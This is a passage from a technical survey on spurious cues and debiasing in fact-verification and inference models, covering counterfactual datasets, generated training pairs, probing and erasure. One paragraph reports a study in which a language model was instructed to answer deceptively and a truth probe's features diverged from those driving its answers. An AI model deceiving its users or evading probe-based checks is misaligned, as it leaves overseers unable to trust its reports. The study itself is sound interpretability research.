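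Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, found many such pairs in Wikipedia's corrections. When an editor changes a fact, the old and new sentences are nearly identical but disagree. The researchers collected about 200 million revisions and used a BERT classifier to select some 305,000 edited sentences that seemed likely to contain a factual change. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them.

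A team of 70 native English speakers then wrote two claims for each revision where possible, and only one if the edit merely added or deleted a fact. For example, an old sentence about spaying listed weight gain as a complication, and the revised sentence described this as a superstition. The old sentence supports the claim "Spayed animals gain weight" and the new one refutes it. The labels are reversed for the claim that the weight gain is a myth. If the two sentences did not directly contradict each other, the writers could use the label NOT ENOUGH INFO.

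This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. A further 163,180 came from FEVER, where annotators rewrote the evidence by hand using the four-pair scheme behind the Symmetric set. The whole dataset, VitaminC, has nearly 489,000 pairs.

A claim-only classifier scored 50% on the part of the dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, the same as always answering SUPPORTS. No claim-only model could do better, because every claim there is paired with one sentence that supports it and one that does not, so the result only confirms the design. The claim might still reveal whether the non-supporting sentence is labelled REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO. When an edit only added a fact, the sentence with the added fact always supports the claim, so the length of the evidence may also have become a cue.

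Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained ALBERT, a BERT variant that shares parameters between layers, on different mixtures of data. Their Adversarial test set contains claims that competitors in the FEVER 2.0 contest wrote to cause errors in models trained on FEVER. The last column below gives the share of FEVER claims on which the larger ALBERT model's prediction changed when the evidence switched between supporting and refuting the claim.

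| Training data | FEVER | Adversarial | Symmetric | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.47% | 72.58% | 87.08% | 64.59% |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 96.81% | 69.97% | 89.75% | 70.44% |
| VitaminC | 75.99% | 82.51% | 94.80% | 89.57% |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 96.05% | 80.94% | 94.80% | 90.94% |

The score in the last column measures almost directly how far the model relies on the evidence, and it rose by 26 points with almost no loss on FEVER. Extra data alone does not explain the gains. Adding MultiNLI helped much less, and with the training set fixed at 100,000 examples, a larger share of VitaminC still raised accuracy on both the Adversarial and the Symmetric tests.

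The Symmetric result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a third of VitaminC was built the same way as the Symmetric test set. The Adversarial claims were not built that way, and the gain on them was 9.9 points with VitaminC alone and 8.4 with both datasets. VitaminC is still used for training, for example by *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking system that retrieves its own evidence and is evaluated on FEVER.

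### Writing the missing pairs automatically

VitaminC needed a large team of annotators, but in *CrossAug*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2021) generated similar pairs from FEVER without any. They trained BART, a text-generating model, on true claims and false versions of them, so that it could turn a supported FEVER claim into one that the evidence refutes. For example, "Little Miss Sunshine was filmed over 30 days" became a claim that filming took less than 10 days. Their program then compared the two claims, looked for the replaced words in the evidence and made the same substitution there.

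The result is two claims and two pieces of evidence, which combine into four pairs in the same way as in the Symmetric set. If the claims differ by more than three words, the program leaves the evidence alone, because long substitutions often produce nonsense. CrossAug added 0.58 new examples for each original one. Lee and colleagues tested it with BERT over five runs:

| Training | FEVER development set | Symmetric | Adversarial | Fool Me Twice |
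|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.15% | 58.77% | 49.66% | 40.81% |
| Paraphrased claims added | 84.33% | 59.02% | 52.53% | 40.60% |
| Product of experts | 86.50% | 65.30% | 51.07% | 46.69% |
| CrossAug | 85.34% | 68.90% | 51.78% | 44.17% |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.70% | 61.00% | 51.96% | 43.06% |
| CrossAug, altered evidence only | 85.87% | 67.06% | 51.46% | 43.70% |

The last two rows are good evidence for the argument about missing examples. Altered evidence makes the same claim appear under two labels, and it alone produced 8.3 of the 10.1 points gained on the Symmetric set, while new claims with the old evidence produced only 2.2.

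The advantage mostly disappears on tests with a different design. On the Adversarial set, CrossAug gained 2.1 points, while paraphrasing, which never changes a label, gained 2.9. On Fool Me Twice, a set of about 13,000 pairs that crowd workers produced in a game, CrossAug gained 3.4 points and product of experts gained 5.9. Averaged over all four tests, CrossAug and product of experts are within 0.2 points of each other. So changing the loss can help about as much as adding data, at least when the dataset is as large as FEVER.

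With only 1% of the training set (2,427 examples), however, CrossAug beat ordinary training on the full set when tested on the Symmetric pairs. Product of experts barely helped at that size, except on Fool Me Twice. One would expect this if discounting depends on exceptions that a small sample rarely contains.

### A few corrective examples

To see how much a small number of hand-written pairs could help, Thorne and Vlachos took a model already trained on FEVER, fine-tuned it on about 700 Symmetric pairs, and tested it on the rest. This fine-tuning works quickly, but it overwrites parameters that the model needs for the original task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

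Their remedy was elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change the parameters that matter most for FEVER:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the loss on the new pairs and $\theta_i^*$ is the value of parameter $i$ before fine-tuning. The factor $F_i$, which comes from the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model is to that parameter on the original data. Thorne and Vlachos approximated it by squaring the gradients on a sample of examples. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty lets parameters that matter little for FEVER move freely and keeps the others near their old values.

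| BERT | FEVER | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.88% | 74.77% |
| New pairs mixed into FEVER's training set | 86.87% | 79.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.82% | 87.07% |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 82.23% | 85.11% |

The penalty recovered 3.4 of the 8.1 points lost on FEVER but lost 2.0 of the 12.3 points gained on the Symmetric set. A penalty that treated all parameters alike recovered only 1.1 points. Mixing the new pairs into the main training set avoided forgetting altogether but helped much less, because the pairs made up under 1% of that set.

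Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to the lack of Symmetric pairs labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. This may also inflate the gain, because the test pairs lack that label too, and a model that stops predicting it will score higher without using the evidence any better.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned ESIM on inference examples built around antonyms, all labelled as contradictions. The model became almost perfect on new examples of that kind, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell to just above chance because it had learned to answer "contradiction" to everything. Elastic weight consolidation reduced this drop, but the corrective data had taught the model a new artefact.

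### Generating examples without naming the cue

CrossAug was designed to address claim cues. In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed for a generator that needs no list of cues. They train a shallow model on a small sample (500 examples for FEVER) and use its confidence in the correct label to measure how biased each example is. They sort the data into five groups by this measure and mark every example with its group. GPT-2 Large then learns to write examples that match a given label and group mark. The researchers use it to generate examples for the less biased groups, discard those whose labels look unreliable, add the rest to the pool and repeat the cycle five times.

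For FEVER, this expanded the data from 243,000 to 607,000 examples. BERT's accuracy rose from 87.06% to 89.61% on the development set, from 56.53% to 70.01% on version 1 of the Symmetric set, and from 63.84% to 72.61% on version 2. Adding product of experts raised accuracy by less than one further point on either version, which suggests that the new examples had already produced most of the improvement that discounting can provide.

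The group marks matter more than the amount of data. Ordinary BERT scored 61.22% on HANS, an inference test where relying on shared words leads to wrong answers. With generated data, the score rose to 63.07% without the marks and 71.68% with them.

However, when Wang and colleagues requested only the least biased group, the generator kept producing pairs in which one sentence negated the other with "not". The shallow model rated that pattern as unbiased, so the generator learned to associate it with the least biased mark. This is a small, well-documented case of an artefact shifting during debiasing. The researchers fixed it by picking at random among the less biased groups and retraining the shallow model on the new data in each cycle. The fix depends on the shallow model detecting each new pattern. *CoBA* (2025), which presents a related method, raises the further concern that examples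 generated against one model's biases may not help a different model.

### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

Swapping a few words works less well when a claim depends on several documents. Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, applied CrossAug to HoVer, a dataset of such claims. An automatic classifier judged that only 31% of the new claims had the intended opposite label. In one example, the new claim was identical to the original.

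Their own method, RACE, edits the evidence first. It finds the names, dates and numbers that the label depends on and replaces or swaps them consistently across all the documents. A checking model confirms that the edited evidence refutes the original claim. A text generator then writes a new claim from the edited evidence, which must mention something from each document. This new claim should be false when paired with the original evidence. About 95% of the claims that passed the final filters had the intended label.

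Zhu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on HoVer plus each kind of new data. The first four test sets cover political news, scientific articles and, in two cases, health:

| Data added to HoVer | PolitiHop | SciFact | HealthVer | PubHealth | Fool Me Twice | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.74% | 62.77% | 54.98% | 53.01% | 61.51% | 67.05% |
| CrossAug | 54.62% | 57.98% | 49.24% | 39.15% | 56.12% | 61.66% |
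| ChatGPT | 44.54% | 60.64% | 51.84% | 45.00% | 50.74% | 68.14% |
| RACE | 52.94% | 65.43% | 55.41% | 53.52% | 62.19% | 66.50% |

CrossAug made the model worse on five of the six sets, as did ChatGPT's examples. Both tended to produce false claims by adding "not" or substituting an antonym, which is how FEVER's annotators created the original problem. RACE avoided the damage, but it gained less than one point on three sets and did slightly worse on VitaminC. Its largest gain, on PolitiHop, became a loss when Zhu and colleagues used a bigger text generator.

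They also added the original claims paired with the edited evidence, so each claim appeared under both labels. According to the argument about missing examples, this should have helped most. It raised PolitiHop to 57.14% but lowered SciFact to 60.11% and PubHealth to 47.87%. One possible reason is that edited evidence appeared only with REFUTES, so the model could learn to recognise edited text instead of comparing it with the claim. CrossAug and VitaminC's FEVER-based pairs avoid this by using each altered sentence with both labels.

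### Artefacts in the new data

These cases all support the main objection to changing the data, which is that people and models who write corrective examples have habits too. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, measured the problem in a GPT-2 generator trained on SNLI. For a feature $x$ that occurs in $n$ examples and a label $l$, they computed

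$$z(x,l)=\frac{\hat p(l\mid x)-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p(l\mid x)$ is the share of those examples with label $l$ and $p_0$ is one third, the share expected by chance. A word that occurs in 100 examples, half of them contradictions, has a $z$ of about 3.5 for that label. If it occurs in 10,000 with the same split, the $z$ is about 35. A filter that rejected examples containing the most suspicious features would have thrown away about 85% of the generated data. Wu and colleagues concluded that adding the data unfiltered would strengthen the artefacts.

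They therefore trained the generator to avoid such features and filtered what remained. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.34% to 82.82% on SNLI-hard, the part of the test set that a model cannot solve from the second sentence alone, but fell from 90.45% to 88.08% on all of SNLI. For comparison, they quote a product-of-experts result of 82.15% on SNLI-hard and 90.11% on SNLI, so here too the new data had no clear advantage over a new loss.

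Data written by larger language models still contains artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A BERT classifier that saw only the second sentence scored between 86% and 96% on the models' data, compared with 72% on the human data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of the sentences containing "swimming" were contradictions. But the models wrote a separate sentence for each label and nobody filtered the results, so the experiment shows the risk of careless generation and is weaker evidence about data that deliberately puts the same sentence under opposite labels.

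*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) seems to offer a counterexample. A claim-only model trained on generated scientific claims was close to chance on the SciFact development set, while one trained on SciFact's own claims did much better. This shows that the generated claims lacked SciFact's artefacts, but they could still have had others that a test on SciFact would not reveal. The survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) describes how that can happen. If all the examples of one class are synthetic, a classifier may learn to tell synthetic text from human text instead of learning the task.

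### What the edits leave out

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) uses a linear model to explain a less obvious weakness of human editing. Each example has robust features, whose relation to the label always holds, and spurious features, whose relation to the label may change in the test data. Suppose an editor flips the label by changing every robust feature and leaves the spurious ones alone. The spurious features then appear equally often with both labels in the combined original and edited data, so the model gives them a weight of zero.

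If the editor changes only some of the robust features, the unchanged ones appear equally often with both labels, just as the spurious features do. The model cannot distinguish these robust features from the spurious ones, so it gives both a weight of zero. If the edited features carry a small enough part of the real signal, training with the new data makes the model worse than training without it.

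Joshi and He found the same pattern in inference data that crowd workers had edited. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them edits of a single type. When those edits only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on new edits of that type but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 69.3% on the negation edits. Training on more types of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, raised accuracy on MultiNLI.

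The crowd workers' edits also strengthened the familiar negation cue by raising the share of contradictions among sentences with a negation word. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not labelled contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited data to 55.7% with edited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) had already reported similar results. A model trained on 8,300 original and edited examples did no better on MultiNLI than one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On a negation test, it did worse than a model trained on only the 1,700 original examples that the editors started from.

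This applies only partly to fact verification. The crowd workers could edit either sentence, so negation words could accumulate under one label. VitaminC keeps the claim fixed and changes the evidence, so words in the claim cannot accumulate in this way. The point about incomplete edits still applies. About half the claims from Wikipedia revisions concern numbers, because editors update those most often. This narrow range may partly explain why the model trained only on VitaminC scored 20 points lower on FEVER than the one trained on FEVER.

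Newer work mostly tries to control what changes along with the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) instructs a language model to edit only the premise, which corresponds to the evidence in fact verification. In *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-4 writes two sentences that support a fact only in combination, so matching the claim against a single sentence is not enough.

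Even a careful edit can introduce irrelevant changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and adds pairs labelled "tie" to teach the model which differences do not matter. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) uses a similar idea for FEVER and VitaminC. It deletes necessary information from the evidence and changes the label to NOT ENOUGH INFO, but it also adds an irrelevant sentence to the original evidence and keeps the label. A model cannot fit both kinds of example by changing its answer whenever the evidence changes.

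## The view that the cue stays inside the model

Reweighting, products of experts and new training pairs all aim to change a model's answers, and researchers have judged them mainly by accuracy on test sets such as Symmetric. Higher accuracy could mean either that the model has stopped encoding whether a claim contains "did not", or that it still encodes this but gives it less influence on the answer.

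Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined models' internal representations. They found that negation words were at least as easy to detect in debiased FEVER models as in ordinary ones. In natural language inference, debiasing often made the cue much easier to detect.

### How a probe measures a cue

Mendelson and Belinkov measured extractability by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on the frozen output of the encoder, which is the part of the model before its final layer.

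For FEVER, the property was whether the claim contained any of 27 negative words, including "not", "never", "nobody" and contractions ending in "n't". Claims with and without such a word were used in equal numbers, so guessing would score 50%. The list covers "did not" but omits "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to", which are also strong cues in FEVER.

The probe's accuracy is an unreliable measure of how clearly the encoder represents a property, because a probe can memorise. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used a probe to identify parts of speech from the lowest layer of ELMo, an older language model, with 93.7% accuracy. When they replaced the true tags with a random tag for each word, accuracy rose to 96.3%.

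They therefore measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who already has the representations. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply. They repeat this with larger and larger training sets until all the labels have arrived. The total cost is the online code length:

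$$L_{\text{online}}=n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_s}\log_2 q_s(y_j\mid z_j)$$

Here $n_1$ is the size of the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels, and $S$ is the number of blocks. For each example $j$ in a later block $B_s$, $q_s(y_j\mid z_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks assigns to the correct label $y_j$ given the representation $z_j$. If the representation encodes the property clearly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. In the ELMo example, the true tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones took 302, so the code length ranks them correctly.

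Mendelson and Belinkov report compression, the length of a uniform code divided by the length of the online code:

$$C=\frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

A uniform code treats all labels as equally likely, so it needs $n$ bits for $n$ yes-or-no labels. A compression of 1 means the representation did not help, and a compression of 3 means each label took a third of a bit on average.

### How much debiasing changes it

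Mendelson and Belinkov trained each FEVER model five times and report the averages. The bias model was a claim-only model, a BERT trained on a small subset of the data, or TinyBERT. "Joint" means that they trained the bias model and the main model together.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.37 | 56.9% | – |
| BERT before training on FEVER | 1.64 | 71.0% | – |
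| BERT, ordinary training | 2.97 | 85.0% | 56.0% |
| Focal loss, claim-only, joint | 3.04 | 87.6% | 62.1% |
| Product of experts, claim-only, joint | 3.00 | 87.9% | 61.9% |
| Confidence regularisation, subset | 3.03 | 87.5% | 56.2% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 3.31 | 87.7% | 62.2% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT, joint | 3.16 | 86.9% | 60.5% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.12 | 87.5% | 61.0% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT, joint | 3.06 | 86.4% | 61.4% |

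Every debiased model has a higher compression than ordinary BERT, but the differences are small. Four of the seven increases are below 0.10, the standard deviation between runs of ordinary BERT. Training on FEVER reduced the number of bits needed to encode a label from about 0.61 to 0.34, and the debiased model with the largest increase in compression still needed 0.30.

The relationship with robustness is also weak. Across the seven models, the correlation between the gain on the Symmetric set and the gain in compression is 0.289, but this depends on the model trained with confidence regularisation, which barely changed either score. Without that model, the correlation in the published averages is about 0.01. The results show that debiasing left the negation cue in place, but they are poor evidence that better debiasing exposes it more.

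The effect is much larger for word overlap in natural language inference, where the probe predicts whether all the words in the second sentence also occur in the first. On MultiNLI, compression rose from 3.2 for ordinary BERT to between 3.6 and 4.9 for the debiased models, an average increase of about a third. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened debiased focal loss by raising its focusing parameter from 1 to 4, overlap became easier to extract. Compression also rose for negation on SNLI, from 3.48 to between 4.41 and 5.24.

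There are exceptions even in natural language inference. On SNLI, two of the debiased models encoded word overlap less clearly than ordinary BERT, although both did better on examples where overlap is misleading. On MultiNLI, robustness correlated negatively (−0.257) with how easily negation could be extracted.

A general improvement in debiased models' representations cannot explain the inference results. Mendelson and Belinkov probed their MultiNLI models for nine other properties, such as tense and sentence length, and found mostly slight differences. Compression rose by about 6% for tense and 7% for the number of the subject, far less than for word overlap. But the average increase for negation on FEVER is only about 4%, which a general effect of this size could account for.

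A probe might also detect the label instead of the cue. Most FEVER claims with "did not" are refuted, so a probe could guess fairly well whether a claim was negated even if the encoder represented only the model's verdict. Mendelson and Belinkov checked for this by probing the examples of each label separately and reported the same trends.

### Training the cue out of the representation

Lyu and colleagues repeated the FEVER probing with their own models and got similar results. Compression was 2.57 for ordinary BERT, 2.68 for reweighting, 2.77 for product of experts and 2.82 for confidence regularisation. They argue that these methods leave the cue in the representation and only change the label the model associates with it, and that this is why accuracy on ordinary data falls.

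Their alternative, debiasing contrastive learning, changes the representation itself. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to place some examples close together and others far apart. For each training example $i$, the method chooses a set of positives $P_i$ to pull closer and a set of negatives $N_i$ to push away. If $z$ is an example's representation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in N_i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

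The product $z_i\cdot z_j$ is larger when two representations are more alike, so the loss falls as the example moves towards its positives and away from its negatives. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. This loss makes up a tenth of the total, and the ordinary classification loss makes up the rest.

The choice of examples makes the method a form of debiasing. To find positives, Lyu and colleagues collect the training examples that a TinyBERT bias model gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.6. These probably contain a cue that points to the wrong label. For each training example, the method then takes the 150 examples in this collection that have the same label but the least similar representations.

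To find a negative for a training example, the method searches the whole training set for the example with a different label whose TinyBERT representation is most similar. It repeats the search at every epoch (one pass through the data), using TinyBERT's encoder from the same stage of TinyBERT's training, because the influence of each cue changes during training. It also uses other negatives from a queue of recent representations.

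Suppose the training example is a refuted claim that contains "did not". Its positives might be refuted claims whose wording made TinyBERT predict SUPPORTS, and its closest negative might be a supported claim that also contains "did not". The encoder therefore has to group the refuted claims by something other than that phrase.

On FEVER, compression fell from 2.57 to 2.21 and probe accuracy from 81.8% to 78.3%. Accuracy rose to 63.27% on version 1 of the Symmetric set and 68.45% on version 2. The development score was 87.12%, compared with 87.06% for ordinary BERT. So a method can make a cue harder to extract and improve robustness without the usual loss of in-distribution accuracy.

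Debiasing contrastive learning is still far from removing the cue, since the probe detects negation words much more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Its advantage over product of experts on version 1 of the Symmetric set is only 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation of either method, even though product of experts made the cue easier to extract and debiasing contrastive learning made it harder. The two methods differ much more clearly on the development set, by nearly five points.

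It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from weakening the cue. When Lyu and colleagues chose the positives and negatives without regard to bias in a test on MultiNLI, accuracy on HANS was 63.2%, compared with 68.3% for the full method and 61.2% for ordinary BERT. Bias-based selection therefore accounts for most of the gain. But Lyu and colleagues did not probe the versions without this selection, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain comes from lower extractability.

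### Encoded is not the same as used

A model can come to rely less on a cue without any change in its representations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained BERT on MultiNLI in the ordinary way. They then froze the encoder and trained a new final layer on data in which every combination of label and negation was equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, while average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Because the encoder had not changed, a probe of its representations would have found the same cue before and after.

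*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a more elaborate method, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst. Most of the benefit came from how the last layer weighted the features, and ordinary training produced features that were about as good. *Complexity Matters* (2024) adds that networks keep spurious features in their representations even after learning the proper ones well.

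Models also encode properties that do not help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained inference models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of mixed data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started a similar model from random vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

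Pretraining explains less of Mendelson and Belinkov's FEVER result, since most of the compression appeared only when BERT learned the task. Representing negation was evidently useful during training on FEVER. It could have been useful because of the artefact, because the model had to interpret negated claims correctly, or both, and a probe cannot distinguish these explanations.

Finding out what a model uses requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's representations and measured the effect on its predictions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much the task depended on it.

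In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B, a larger language model, when they instructed it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, to compare the features that mattered to a truth probe with those that mattered to the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 for both. Deleting shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

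*Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, warns that a cue can become almost undetectable to a linear probe and still affect the decision. The network may encode the cue in a form that the probe misses, or may already have used it in a further computation. The fall in compression that Lyu and colleagues report therefore does not prove that their model relies less on negation.

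### Irrelevant cues and necessary cues

Whether a model should lose a cue altogether depends on what the cue contributes to the true label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* makes this precise with two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a feature $x$ and a label $y$, the probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce $y$:

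$$\mathrm{PN}=P(Y_{\neg x}\neq y\mid x,\,y),\qquad \mathrm{PS}=P(Y_{x}=y\mid \neg x,\,\neg y)$$

Here $Y_x$ is the label the text would have with the feature, and $Y_{\neg x}$ is the label it would have if something else replaced the feature.

An irrelevant feature has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency. For example, the name of a film's director may predict whether a review is positive, but swapping it for another name leaves the sentiment unchanged. Negation has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. Deleting "not" will often change the label, but "not" alone does not determine the label. The researchers estimated the probability of necessity by replacing features in 20 inference examples and relabelling the results. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark they had planted. The sample is tiny, but the difference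 between the planted mark and the other two features is large enough to be convincing.

This distinction suggests a harmless explanation for Mendelson and Belinkov's findings. To understand "not good", a model has to combine "not" with "good", and a probe can detect the "not" in the combination. Such a feature should remain easy to extract even when it no longer correlates with the label, whereas an irrelevant one should become harder to extract. The researchers confirmed this in small networks trained on sequences of numbers, where they could control the correlation exactly.

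Their results for RoBERTa on MultiNLI are less tidy. The planted cue was "!!" at the end of the second sentence. It appeared in a quarter of the examples, and 90% of those had the label "neutral". The table gives the compression for each cue:

| Training | Negation | Word overlap | Planted "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subset of the data | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
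| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The results of balancing the data fit well with the explanation that models keep the cues they need. Balancing left negation and overlap as easy to extract as before but greatly weakened the planted mark, which has no legitimate use. Product of experts and debiased focal loss fit this explanation much less well, because they left the mark almost as easy to extract as ordinary training did. The model's needs can explain why negation survives debiasing, but these two methods seem to leave cues in the representation whether the model needs them or not.

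### When erasing a cue is the right aim

Erasing a cue is a sensible goal when the cue is irrelevant. A FEVER model loses no useful information if it cannot detect which placeholder stands for missing evidence, and it cannot rely on a cue that its representation lacks. Negation, however, affects whether a claim is true. If a model erased every trace of it, "Tim Roth acted in the film" and "Tim Roth did not act in the film" would have the same representation when paired with the same evidence. The model would give both claims the same label, so it would get at least one wrong whenever the evidence showed whether he acted in the film.

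*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* tested erasure with iterative null-space projection. This method trains a linear probe for the cue, deletes the direction $w$ that the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe:

$$z'=z-\frac{w\cdot z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Erasing the planted punctuation had little effect on accuracy. Word overlap took about 300 rounds to erase, and accuracy fell sharply on examples with high overlap where the second sentence did not follow from the first. As negation was erased, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly.

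These drops alone do not prove that the model needed the cue, because the method itself can cause them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use task features even when the cue's features are enough to identify it perfectly. Deleting the probe's direction then also removes information the model needs for the task. They trained a MultiNLI classifier that did not use negation and applied the same projection to it. Whenever negation correlated with the label in the data used for erasure, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

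This objection is weaker against the word-overlap experiment, which used data where the cue and the label were independent. The MultiNLI classifier of Kumar and colleagues did not collapse on that data. Still, 300 rounds can delete up to 300 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, some of which may have held other useful information.

Erasure can make a classifier rely more on the cue, as Kumar and colleagues found when they stopped the projection early in an artificial task. They also tried adversarial removal, which trains the encoder to make a probe fail. On MultiNLI, this reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation, and it made a classifier that had not used the cue start using it. Newer methods try to limit the damage. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026), for example, keeps the edited representations close to ones the model produces naturally, which preserves more of the other information.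 This helps when the cue is entangled with useful information, but not when the model needs the cue itself.

For FEVER, it would help to separate the wording of a negation from its meaning. A model could fail to encode whether a claim said "did not visit Athens" or "stayed away from Athens" and still encode that the visit never happened. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that their probe does not capture these finer aspects of meaning, and that greater extractability is not necessarily bad.

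The same uncertainty applies to debiasing contrastive learning. Its lower compression is a real improvement if the method mainly removed information about a claim's wording. If it also removed some information about the claim's meaning, the model should do worse on claims whose label depends on a negation, but Lyu and colleagues do not report accuracy on those claims separately.

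## The view that suppressing one cue raises reliance on others

A model that stops relying on the phrase "did not" must base its answers on something else. Researchers who discount cues or add training pairs hope the model will use the evidence, but training rewards anything that predicts the label, and another artefact may be easier to learn than the evidence. If so, debiasing may only shift the model's reliance from a cue that researchers measure to one they don't.

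### Why the next cue benefits

Suppose that a dataset has two equally common labels and two cues. Cue A points to the correct label in 90% of examples and cue B in 80%, and the two are independent given the label. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the cues point to SUPPORTS and −1 when they point to REFUTES. A model that has learned both cues adds up their log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{SUPPORTS})}{p(\text{REFUTES})}=a\log 9+b\log 4$$

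When the cues disagree, the model's prediction follows cue A because log 9 is larger than log 4. Cue B affects the model's confidence but never its answer. If A points to SUPPORTS, switching B from SUPPORTS to REFUTES lowers the probability of SUPPORTS from 0.97 to 0.69.

A bias model can supply the term for A during training, as in product of experts, and be discarded afterwards. The main model then keeps only $b\log 4$, so its answers depend on B alone, and switching B lowers the probability of SUPPORTS from 0.80 to 0.20. Reliance on B has doubled, although the model gives B no more weight than before.

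Discounting A also increases the benefit of learning B. In ordinary training, a model that already uses A can reduce its average loss by only 0.07 if it also learns B. If the experimenter reweights the examples so that A is right only half the time, B still predicts the correct label in 80% of the weighted data, and learning it reduces the loss by 0.19.

However, the model may not shift to the remaining cue if it also learns to compare the claim with the evidence. If this comparison gives the right label 99% of the time, it contributes log 99, or 4.6, which is more than both cues together. The risk of a shift is greatest when the remaining cue is easier to learn than the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the related point that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

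### A known cue and a hidden one

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in each of six datasets, none of them FEVER, and debiased BERT against only one of the two. In three of the datasets, the model reads a pair of number sequences and has to compare their first numbers, compare the sums of their first five numbers, or decide whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use pairs of English sentences to test synonyms and antonyms, the logic of "and" and "or", and using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

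The known cue is a particular word or number, and the hidden cue is a match between the two sentences. Neither is relevant to the correct answer. In the synonym task, both sentences have the form "What the group hate most is the illness", and the label depends on whether their final words are synonyms. For the known cue, the researchers changed "hate" in some examples to "like" for one label and "love" for the other. For the hidden cue, each sentence in some pairs begins with "What we think" or "What we believe", and these openings match for one label and differ for the other.

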